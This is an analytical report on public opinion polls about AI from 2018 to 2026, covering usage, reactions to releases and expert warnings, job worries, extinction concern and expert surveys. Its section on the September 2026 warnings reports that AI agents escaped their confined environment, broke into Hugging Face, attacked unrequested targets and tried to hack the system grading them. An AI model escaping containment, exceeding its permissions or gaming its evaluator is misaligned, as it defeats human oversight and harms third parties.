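People who felt they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned than those who felt they knew hardly anything, but they were also more likely to expect more good than harm. Both gaps are well outside the margin of error, but the 7-point gap in expecting more harm is not. As in Denmark, the people most familiar with AI were the most likely to have an opinion. They particularly distrusted the people in charge, and using a chatbot would do little to reduce that distrust.

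Young adults use AI more than older adults but are also more pessimistic about it, which shows why comparisons between groups can mislead. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. King's College London found the same pattern in Britain, where Generation Z used AI more regularly than millennials and baby boomers but was also more likely to see more risks than benefits. Among all British respondents, the share seeing more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

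Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the British report, concluded that companies are wrong to assume that the people most familiar with a technology will like it most. The generational figures don't establish this, because young people may be gloomier about AI for other reasons, such as their job prospects, while young users may still be more favourable than young non-users. The American comparison from August 2024, which allowed for age, found that users were more positive than non-users. A company could therefore be right that its users like AI better than other people do, even if the public turns against AI as the number of users grows.

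The randomised evidence is also getting old. Haslberger's and Schmidt's teams both ran their studies in 2023, with chatbots that could draft an email or summarise a text. AI agents in late 2026 can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Britons who watched a chatbot improve an email became no more afraid for their jobs, but they might react differently to seeing an agent do a day's work.

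## Do releases move opinion, or the warnings and news around them?

Personal use of ChatGPT can't explain the rise in concern among Americans in 2023, because too few of them had used it by August. People may instead have reacted to what they heard about the new systems' abilities, to experts' warnings, to news coverage in general, or to slower changes such as layoffs and the building of data centres. Under each explanation, opinion should change at different times and among different groups.

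| Explanation | When opinion should change | Whose opinion should change most |
|---|---|---|
| The release itself | Within weeks of a release, even if nobody issues a warning | People who hear what the system can do |
| Expert warnings | Soon after a warning, even without a new release, and mainly on the danger it describes | People who hear the warning and trust whoever gave it |
| News coverage | As coverage grows or turns negative, then less as it subsides | People who follow the news closely |
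| Slower causes | Gradually, starting before a release and continuing after it | People in exposed jobs, or living near new data centres |

These explanations overlap because most people learn about releases and warnings from the news, and a release can prompt a warning within days. The timing of a change in opinion can therefore count against an explanation more easily than it can confirm one.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

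OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) describes the statement's signatories as hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the top American companies.

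All three events came between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, so the 14-point rise in concern can't be attributed to any one event. YouGov and Rethink Priorities each polled Americans on dates that separate the events better.

| Question | First reading in 2023 | Second reading in 2023 | Main events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI text generation will be bad for society | 36% (January) | 34% (May) | GPT-4 and the pause letter |
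| Rethink Priorities: worry about AI in daily life | 28% worry at least a fair amount (April) | Hardly changed (June) | The extinction statement |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April) | 43% (November) | The extinction statement |

In April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more. When it surveyed 2,407 adults in June, after the extinction statement, daily worry had hardly changed. Samples of this size could differ by about 3 points by chance, so the surveys could have missed a small effect, but not a jump like the one Pew found.

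Daily worry may be unusually hard to shift, though. Someone could read the statement and agree with it without worrying more from day to day. Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry because people who tell a pollster they are "concerned" about extinction might only mean that extinction would be terrible.

YouGov's question about extinction should be more sensitive to such a change of mind, and it shows no increase either. But by November the statement was more than five months old, so a brief reaction could already have faded. YouGov's British poll began the day after the statement and may have recorded such a reaction.

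The belief that AI is dangerous was already common before the statement. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) appeared on 17 May, almost two weeks earlier. In January, before GPT-4 and the pause letter, Monmouth had found 55% worried about a threat to human existence. The two polls' questions differ too much to show whether worry rose between January and May.

The effects of GPT-4 and the pause letter are harder to judge, and the polls can't separate them because no pollster repeated a question in the eight days between the two events. Americans' view of AI text generation didn't worsen between January and May, which is evidence that neither event turned people against chatbots. But the letter was about more powerful systems still to come, and people could have grown warier of those while warming to existing chatbots.

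YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour of the pause the letter proposed, depending on the wording, and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour and 25% against when it also mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed. Both pollsters asked because the letter had made a pause a topic of debate, and neither had an earlier figure for comparison, so the results don't show that the letter changed anyone's mind.

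Gradual causes don't explain 2023 well, because Pew's measure of concern rose in a single step that year and then stopped rising. Worry about jobs doesn't seem to have kept growing either. Quinnipiac University polls found that 24% of employed adults were concerned in May 2023 that AI might make their job obsolete, and 21% were in April 2025.

### Dutch readers and the news they saw

The most direct evidence about news coverage comes from the University of Amsterdam. Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that 11 Dutch newspapers and news sites published between January and October 2023. They used a language model to classify each sentence mentioning ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive, and checked 100 of its decisions against a human's. They linked the coverage to their panel of Dutch adults, who answered questions about ChatGPT in four rounds (January–February,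 March–April, July–August and September–October).

The researchers linked respondents to news coverage through their reading habits. At the start of the study, respondents reported how many days a week they read each outlet. The researchers multiplied that number by the count of ChatGPT articles the outlet had published in the four weeks before each wave, then added up the results. For example, if someone reads a newspaper five days a week and a news site two days a week, and the newspaper has run 10 such articles and the site 20, their exposure is 5 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 90. To measure exposure to a particular tone, the researchers also multiplied each outlet's result by its average tone before adding. If the newspaper's tone is slightly negative (−0.2) and the site's slightly positive (+0.1), this reader's score is −10 + 4 = −6.

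News exposure helped people find out that ChatGPT existed. In the first of the four waves, 56% had heard of it. Of those who hadn't, 38% had by the second wave, 39% of the rest had by the third, and 28% of those remaining had by the fourth. With other characteristics held at their average, the model predicts that 54% of people whose news exposure was one standard deviation above average would learn about ChatGPT between waves, compared with 45% of those one standard deviation below.

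Exposure to strongly positive or negative coverage of ChatGPT had no detectable effect on what people thought of it. Respondents rated how large its effect on society would be, and whether it would make society worse or better, on 1-to-7 scales. People who had seen more of this coverage didn't come to expect a larger effect on society, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a difference much bigger than 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of exposure. The estimates for whether ChatGPT would make society worse or better were in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant.

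Across the four waves, respondents came to expect a somewhat smaller and slightly better effect on society. GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared during this period. Dubèl and colleagues looked for a moral panic, a burst of exaggerated public alarm about something new, and found no clear sign of one among readers or in the news.

That second finding limits the first, because Dutch readers saw no surge of hostile coverage and the study can't show how they would have responded to one. Coverage of ChatGPT grew and then declined, but its overall tone hardly changed, and the share of negative sentences fell a little. The study also counted only articles that mentioned ChatGPT, so it would have missed an article about extinction that didn't. And because it compares heavy readers with light ones, it could miss the effect of a warning that everyone hears, since both groups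 may change together.

Still, the result matches what seems to have happened in South Korea after AlphaGo, when public attention to AI changed more clearly than fear of it. It conflicts a little with the American experiment of February 2023, in which workers' views changed after they read experts' comments about AI. People in a study read the comments they are given, but they might skim past the same comments in a newspaper, so experts can persuade people in a study and still have little effect on national opinion.

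### Who gave the warnings of September 2026

A second test came in September 2026, this time with people who run AI companies warning about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that agents it was testing escaped their confined environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code.

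AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* shows that the warnings had been building for months. In early June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for AI development to slow or pause. In late July, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace.

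The most prominent warnings then came within a single week. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two days later *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, publicly agreed.

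In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about such dangers from them.

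The effects of warnings and capabilities are hard to separate in the September events, because the Hugging Face break-in was itself an unplanned public demonstration of what AI could do. If concern had jumped that month, either the warnings or the incident behind them could plausibly have been the cause. The lack of a jump is more informative, because it counts against a large, immediate effect from either.

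### The polls that followed

Public First, a London polling company, was running a survey for the news outlet Politico the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll from the following weekend. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll later in the month, for which AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, interviewed a random sample. YouGov and Quinnipiac also polled Americans in September.

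The table puts these polls in order. A dash means that the pollster's result came without an earlier figure for comparison.

| Interviews, September 2026 | Pollster | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 | Public First | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | – |
| 17–20 | Reuters/Ipsos | 39% say AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) |
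| 18–21 | YouGov | 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious | Concern "rising quickly", by YouGov's account |
| 24–28 | AP-NORC | 64% say AI is developing too quickly | – |
| Published on 30 September | Quinnipiac | 53% expect more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) |

Only Ipsos and Quinnipiac provide two figures for the same question, and neither pair shows a clear change. The Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin for the difference is about 4 points, and the true change was probably between a fall of 1 point and a rise of 7. The "new high" in the Reuters headline is accurate, but Ipsos had asked the question only since March. Quinnipiac's figure was 2 points lower than in March, though opinion could have improved over the summer and worsened again in September.

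These results make a jump as large as the one Pew found in 2023 very unlikely. In the Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, so ignorance of the warnings can't explain these results.

Distrust might explain part of the weak response. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in the Public First survey, about half thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing.

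Pollsters ask about catastrophe when it is in the news, which can make the September polls look like evidence of a surge in concern. Public First found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. These figures don't show how many people felt the same in August. In Britain, an earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 adults, taken in December, found that 75% were already concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

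Support for slowing AI development isn't new either. In the Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Public First found 48% in favour of pausing and 31% in favour of continuing. Support for a pause looked similar in April 2023, before AI agents could do anything comparable to the Hugging Face break-in. The questions are too different to measure a trend, but the heads of AI companies seem to have adopted a position that much of the public already held.

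A warning about agents might still have changed what people fear about AI without changing their overall opinion of it, which is what both repeated questions measure. YouGov's articles on the United States and Britain describe rising worry, which may reflect a real change in narrower opinions but may also reflect an increase that began well before September. YouGov's question about AI ending the human race would be a better test than a general question if there were results from both August and late September.

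### Jobs and data centres

American opinion had turned more negative well before the September warnings, so something else must have caused that.

Worry about jobs changed at roughly the same time as general opinion of AI, which improved a little and then soured. The share of workers concerned about their own job dipped to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% by March 2026. Gallup found that 79% of Americans in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, who also became more negative about AI overall, the share rose from 62% to 75%.

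This is the best case for a slower cause, but it has two weaknesses. First, the polls measure worry about losing jobs, not layoffs, and people may worry because they have read about a new release. A more capable model could then be the original cause of a change that looks gradual. Second, people may blame AI for a weak economy. In Britain, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54% of adults were worried about employment, 13 points more than a year earlier, while the labour market was slowing and one in eight employers had made redundancies.

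Data centres are a weaker explanation for changes in opinion about AI. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to building them nearby grew sharply in 2026, while views of AI's impact on the country didn't worsen. If anger about data centres were spreading to AI in general, those views should have worsened at least somewhat.

### What it would take to find out

The mathematical results that AI systems produced in October and November 2026 could provide a cleaner test of whether releases alone move opinion. A proof makes news because of what the system did, and it directly threatens few people's jobs. But the latest American surveys that repeat earlier questions date from September, before those results. An October survey by Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* can't show a change because it is a single reading.

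Most survey series are too infrequent to separate the effect of one event from that of another. Our World in Data highlights two YouGov surveys that track American views of automation and machine intelligence, and both have new results only twice a year. Several new models, the Hugging Face break-in, the petition and Amodei's essay could all fall within one six-month gap in 2026.

Daily polling before and after an unexpected release would help much more. If people expect the release, coverage starts early, and polls from the days before it no longer show what people thought without that coverage. The samples would also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change between the week before and the week after at 95% confidence, pollsters would need more than 600 interviews a day, even with simple random sampling. With 300 a day, they would miss a change of that size about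 half the time.

Jones's daily survey of support for AI development, which began in April 2024, could help separate the effect of releases from that of the warnings and news around them, if its daily samples are large enough. Researchers would need to compare several releases, including some that were quickly followed by expert warnings, some that weren't, and some that came out in weeks when other news pushed AI off the front pages.

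An experiment could separate the causes more directly. Researchers could randomly divide people into four groups and show one a new system's abilities, one an expert warning, one both and one neither. They would then ask everyone an established survey question, such as Pew's, the same day and a month later. The second interview matters most, because a brief reaction can't explain a three-year rise. Researchers would still need to check any lasting effect against real events, because people outside a study choose what to read.

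Researchers can check whether people's views changed after a release or warning by returning to a panel they had already interviewed. Both of the Annenberg panel's 2026 rounds of interviews came before September. In a third round, the researchers could find out who had changed their mind about AI, and whether they had heard the warnings, tried a new model or lost a job in the meantime.

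## Which risks do people put first?

People who are wary of AI can have different dangers in mind, from fake videos to the end of humanity. Fake information, misuse of personal data and lost jobs usually come near the top when pollsters ask about particular risks, and most people also say they are concerned about human survival. But hardly anyone mentions AI when asked to name the most important public issue, and few people bring up extinction from AI unless a pollster mentions it first.

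### Four ways to measure a priority

Pollsters can ask people to rate each risk separately, to choose between risks, to name a risk without seeing a list, or to rank AI against other public issues such as prices and healthcare. These methods can produce very different results even when people's opinions are the same. Suppose everyone in a country rates the cost of living at 9 out of 10 for seriousness, fake news made with AI at 7, job losses from AI at 6 and extinction from AI at 5. A pollster who asks about each risk separately, and counts 5 or more as "concerned", will report that 100% are concerned about extinction. A pollster who asks which AI risk is worst will report that 0% choose extinction, and one who asks for the most important issue facing the country will find that nobody mentions AI.

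People asked to name a risk unprompted mention whatever comes to mind, which depends partly on the news, and may leave out something they would call serious if reminded of it. Ratings are therefore best for showing how widespread a worry is, and the other methods for showing how it ranks against other worries.

### Fake information, misused data and crime

In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics, the British government's statistics agency, asked 3,510 people aged 16 or over how AI could negatively affect their lives (ONS, 2026). They could choose several answers. Difficulty in telling whether news or information is fake was chosen by 81%, use of their personal data without consent by 77%, and a greater chance of experiencing cybercrime by 63%. Only 7% thought AI couldn't affect their lives negatively, while 41% thought it couldn't have a positive effect.

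These percentages show how many people recognised each harm, but not how much it bothered them, so someone mildly annoyed by fake pictures counts the same as someone who fears for democracy.

In Clearer Thinking's American study from October 2025, 403 people read 16 concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, and rated each from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned) (Travis M., *What's scaring people about AI?*). Misinformation came first, then scams and manipulation, then the use of AI for authoritarian control. Job losses came fourth, the concentration of power fifth, weapons that kill without human oversight sixth, and the gradual handing over of control to AI seventh.

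The top three were clearly ahead of nearly everything else, but the averages below them were so close that chance could account for much of the order. Every concern averaged more than 2, or "somewhat concerned", except the possibility that AI systems themselves might suffer. The descriptions probably raised some of the ratings, since they included alarming examples, such as scammers who clone a child's voice to get money from a parent.

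In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, and on promoting technological innovation, but differed more on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

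People can easily agree like this because nobody has to give anything up. A person can rate both innovation and workers' jobs as very important, even though a government may have to choose between them.

### When people have to choose

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll that asked Americans whether the government should put helping workers or encouraging innovation first. Helping workers who lose their jobs to AI was the choice of 58%, even if that limited technology companies' profits. Another 20% preferred incentives for companies to keep innovating, even if Americans lost jobs as a result, and 22% weren't sure. The wording may have helped the workers' side, since the alternative described companies profiting "while eliminating jobs". Blue Rose also tests how much political messages raise support for Democrats, which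 is a reason to read its questions carefully. Still, people who had voted for Donald Trump preferred helping workers by 50% to 24%.

In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse was the more common concern even though the poll came out less than three weeks after Amodei's warning about swarms of agents, when that danger was in the news.

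Although only a third of Americans chose agents, more may fear AI systems acting on their own. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival, so at least 40% of adults must have had that concern without choosing agents. The choice is also uneven because people can use AI for anything from fraud to war, while most respondents have probably never seen an agent do serious damage.

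### Fewer jobs, but not necessarily mine

Job loss is one of the few specific risks that American pollsters have asked about repeatedly. The table uses results from Pew Research Center and the Quinnipiac University Poll.

| Effect of AI on the number of jobs | Pew, Aug 2024 | Pew, June 2026 | Quinnipiac, Apr 2025 | Quinnipiac, Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 64% | 71% | 56% | 70% |
| Not much difference | 14% | 10% | 24% | 18% |
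| More | 5% | 5% | 13% | 7% |
| Not sure or no answer | 16% | 15% | 7% | 5% |

Both pollsters found a clear rise. If Pew's 2024 sample was about as large as its 2026 one, the margin of error for its 7-point change is about 2.5 points.

Quinnipiac's increase is twice as large as Pew's. Only Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, but that doesn't explain the difference, because among people who gave an opinion, the share expecting fewer jobs still rose much more at Quinnipiac (from 60% to 74%) than at Pew (from 77% to 83%). The dates may matter more. Quinnipiac's first reading was in April 2025, when workers were also less worried about their own jobs than they had been in 2023. If pessimism about jobs dipped that spring, Pew would have missed it, because it published no reading between August 2024 and June 2026. The questions also differ, since Pew asks about the next 20 years and Quinnipiac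 sets no date.

Young adults' views on jobs changed most. Pew Research Center reports that the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 rose from 69% to 72%.

Far fewer people worry about their own job, though that worry has also grown since 2025. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, and 48% weren't concerned at all. Clearer Thinking found the same contrast for AI's effects in general. In its study, 43% of participants were more concerned for society than for themselves, and 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

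Workers can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still expect to keep their own without engaging in wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers would keep theirs. Some older workers also expect to retire before AI can replace them. To show that people are too optimistic about their own jobs, a pollster would have to ask each worker to estimate both the chance of losing their own job and the chance that a typical worker will lose theirs. If the average for "my job" were well below the average for "a typical job", some people would have to be wrong.

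Concern about job losses depends on how soon they would come as well as on whom they would affect. In Blue Rose's March 2026 survey, 79% of respondents were concerned that young people would find fewer job openings because of AI, and 77% that entire industries would disappear faster than new ones could replace them. Only 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year.

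Britons show a similar pattern. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, found that 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, and 57% thought it would eliminate far more jobs than it created. About a third (32%) thought AI was already mainly replacing workers, and 47% expected it to be doing so in five years. Employers were less pessimistic, with only 37% expecting AI to eliminate far more jobs than it created, though they have an obvious interest in taking that view.

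When ONS asked about people's own lives, 47% of Britons under 30 and 49% of those aged 30 to 49 thought AI could put their job at risk. Both figures are well above Quinnipiac's 30%, but agreeing that something could happen is easier than being concerned about it. The share fell to 24% among people aged 50 to 69 and 4% among those aged 70 or over, many of whom did not have a job.

ONS also found that the share of adults in Britain who called employment an important issue facing the country rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% a year later and 54% in June 2026. The question doesn't mention AI, and a slowing labour market would probably have raised the figure anyway. But over roughly the same period, the share who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38%, after hardly changing between November 2023 and August 2024. ONS slightly altered its definition of AI during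 the rise, and fewer people answered "don't know", but these changes are unlikely to account for all 13 points. British opinion of AI therefore seems to have worsened after 2024, which one-off surveys couldn't show.

In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had already lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research suggests the actual share of job losses from AI is smaller. Both can be true, because many people can know about the same layoff. If 3 in every 1,000 people had lost a job to AI and each respondent knew 100 people, about 26% of respondents would know at least one of them. A bigger reason to doubt the respondents' beliefs is that they may not know why the person was dismissed.

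### Extinction, with and without a prompt

Respondents are less likely to name AI as a cause of human extinction when they think of causes themselves than when they choose from a list. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers, and the researchers checked the sorting. The table compares the results with those of YouGov's 2023 survey, which let people pick up to three causes from a list.

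| Cause of extinction | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 | Named without a list, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (2024: nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction) | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 17% | 9% |

Most figures should be higher in the second column, because nearly everyone in the 2024 survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents averaged about two. Nuclear weapons are an exception, but many people wrote "war", and 75% mentioned either war or weapons of mass destruction. There is no similar explanation for AI, which only 9% named, although one might have expected about 25% with three answers each instead of two.

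The list probably accounts for only part of the gap. YouGov questioned people just after the extinction statement of May 2023, when the danger was in the news. The 2024 survey recruited participants through Prolific, whose users may differ from other Britons even after weighting. But earlier unprompted surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory produced similarly low figures, about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

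Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons why a list raises the figure. People may not think of AI as a threat to humanity until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may already have thought of it but be embarrassed to write it down until seeing it on a list reassures them that it is a respectable answer. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and only the first would mean that the worry is far from people's minds.

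Other worries about AI seem to come to mind more easily than extinction. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* appeared in the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Although the media were again full of warnings about humanity's future, only 18% of Britons said the risk to human survival was their first thought about AI, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. The figures had been essentially the same in May. But someone who thinks first of their job might still consider extinction far worse.

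### AI among other public issues

People give AI its lowest priority when they have to weigh it against all their other political concerns. *The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

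A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two issues, so only about 2% held both views. Roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding could move either figure by a point or two. Voters who expected AI to end humanity were therefore about as likely as other voters to treat it as a leading political issue.

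The poll does not fully support the magazine's headline. A voter can care a lot about AI and still rank it third, behind prices and healthcare.

AI also ranks low when voters answer open-ended questions. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Economic issues came first, with 29%. AI isn't among the issues that at least 4% of voters named. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports a June poll of 2,000 voters whose results list climate change, named by 1%, but not AI. These polls may miss a few people who worry about AI, since an answer such as "jobs" would probably count as the economy.

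In a Blue Rose survey of 8,559 people in January 2026, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen more over the previous year than any other issue.

### Do people mean it when they say extinction is likely?

These results may mean that most people have rarely thought about extinction, so they form an opinion when the pollster asks and forget it soon afterwards. This would explain why so few people mention AI unprompted, and why belief in extinction has so little effect on voters' priorities.

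Blue Rose's March survey provides a small example of how a question can produce worry. In it, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job in that time for any reason. The second concern includes the first, so it should be at least as common. Mentioning AI seems to have made job loss easier to imagine, and a question about AI ending humanity could have a similar effect.

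People can rank an issue low and still be sincere in their beliefs about it. Only 1% of voters in the Napolitan survey named climate change, which doesn't mean the other 99% don't believe in it. When asked for the most important issue, people tend to name problems they face now, such as the price of food, rather than dangers that may be years away. They may also see little point in choosing a party based on its AI policy. In the July survey by Daniller and colleagues, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the 12 issues covered. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit.

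Lakshya Jain, who runs political data for *The Argument*, thinks that a danger stays theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that their opinions can then change quickly. He compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer after the Supreme Court did it in 2022. *The Argument* found a hint of the same pattern with AI. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which it calls the two most exposed to AI.

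The comparison with abortion has limits. Americans had argued about abortion for decades before the 2022 ruling, which led many to act on firm opinions they already held, while views on AI are still forming. People also can't experience extinction and then vote differently, so lesser incidents would have to change their votes. In one such incident, AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but general opinion of AI hardly changed in the weeks after the September warnings about the break-in.

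A pollster could test whether voters' answers about extinction are shallow or sincere by asking the question, giving them arguments on both sides, and asking again a month later. Shallow answers should change a lot, in either direction, while sincere ones should mostly stay the same, even among people who still care more about prices. *The Argument* asked only once, so its poll can't distinguish between the two.

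### What has changed since 2018?

The best earlier ranking comes from Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. They asked about AI first as one of 15 global risks and then as a source of 13 problems. Each person rated five risks and five problems, all chosen at random.

Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* shows that respondents gave an average chance of 45% that intended or unintended consequences of AI would cause "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment" within ten years. This was level with synthetic biology and below all the other global risks they rated, including natural disasters (69%) and cyber attacks (68%). Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people either didn't consider AI very dangerous or expected the danger to come after the ten-year period.

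Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives the ratings of the 13 problems. The table shows eight of them.

| Problem in 2018 | Average chance of affecting many Americans within ten years | Average importance of managing it, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 69% | 2.53 |
| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 |
| Cyber attacks | 66% | 2.59 |
| Job losses | 62% | 2.50 |
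| AI acting against its users' values | 60% | 2.55 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 2.58 |
| Critical failure of AI systems | 55% | 2.47 |

In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), respondents rated a critical AI failure as the least important of 13 risks, although the question described an accident that kills at least a tenth of humanity. They gave a higher rating to AI that goes against its users' values, for example by physically hurting someone. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that respondents must have considered likelihood, since the accident would obviously be worse if it happened. Considering likelihood could also explain why voters in 2026 rank AI below the cost of living, which is already hurting them, but it doesn't explain why some voters who think extinction is likely still rank AI low.

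The top worries have changed little. Fake content, privacy and cyber attacks were among the top four problems in 2018, and they closely match the three harms that Britons chose most often in 2026. Surveillance, the fourth problem in 2018, resembles the authoritarian control that ranked third in Clearer Thinking's study. Zhang and Dafoe noted that the media were covering these subjects heavily in 2018. Facebook's head had testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data leak two months before the survey. The same worries have persisted for eight years, which suggests that they didn't depend on that scandal.

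Fear of job losses has grown. In 2018 it ranked in the middle of the list of risks, and about a quarter of respondents answered "don't know" when asked about AI's effect on jobs. By 2026, 71% of Americans expected fewer jobs, and protecting workers was one of their leading priorities for government. Since no pollster has repeated the 2018 list, it isn't clear how far job losses have moved up relative to other risks.

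The age pattern has also changed. In 2018, 85% of Americans over 73 called each problem very important to manage, compared with 40% of those under 38. By 2026, people under 30 were as likely as the middle-aged to expect job losses, and more likely than those aged 65 or over.

There is no good evidence that any particular fear has faded. The safety of self-driving vehicles ranked fifth in 2018, when risks are ranked by likelihood multiplied by importance. It isn't among the leading concerns in the 2025 and 2026 surveys, but a risk can also drop out of the top ranks because researchers leave it off the list.

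AI agents are the main addition to people's concerns. The 2018 survey already covered AI that acts against people's wishes, but respondents then had to imagine such a system. The Hugging Face break-in gave people a real example, and in September 2026 a third of Americans considered autonomous agents a greater danger than people who use AI to do harm.

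## Have public views tracked expert estimates of risk?

People usually judge whether the public worries too much or too little about AI by asking experts how large the risks are. Public concern has followed expert opinion only loosely. In 2023, Americans became much more concerned about AI, while researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction stayed about the same. However, researchers did expect machines to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than they had predicted a year earlier.

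Experts also disagree so widely that there is no single estimate for the public to follow. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the prominent researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

### Who the experts are

Each survey of experts defines them differently.

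- McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 people in the United States for Pew. All had been authors or presenters at one of 21 AI conferences, some of them on business, policy or ethics.
- AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading technical venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report its 2023 survey, which 2,778 people took, or 15% of those contacted.
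- University College London (UCL) put one open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. The results are in an article by Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*
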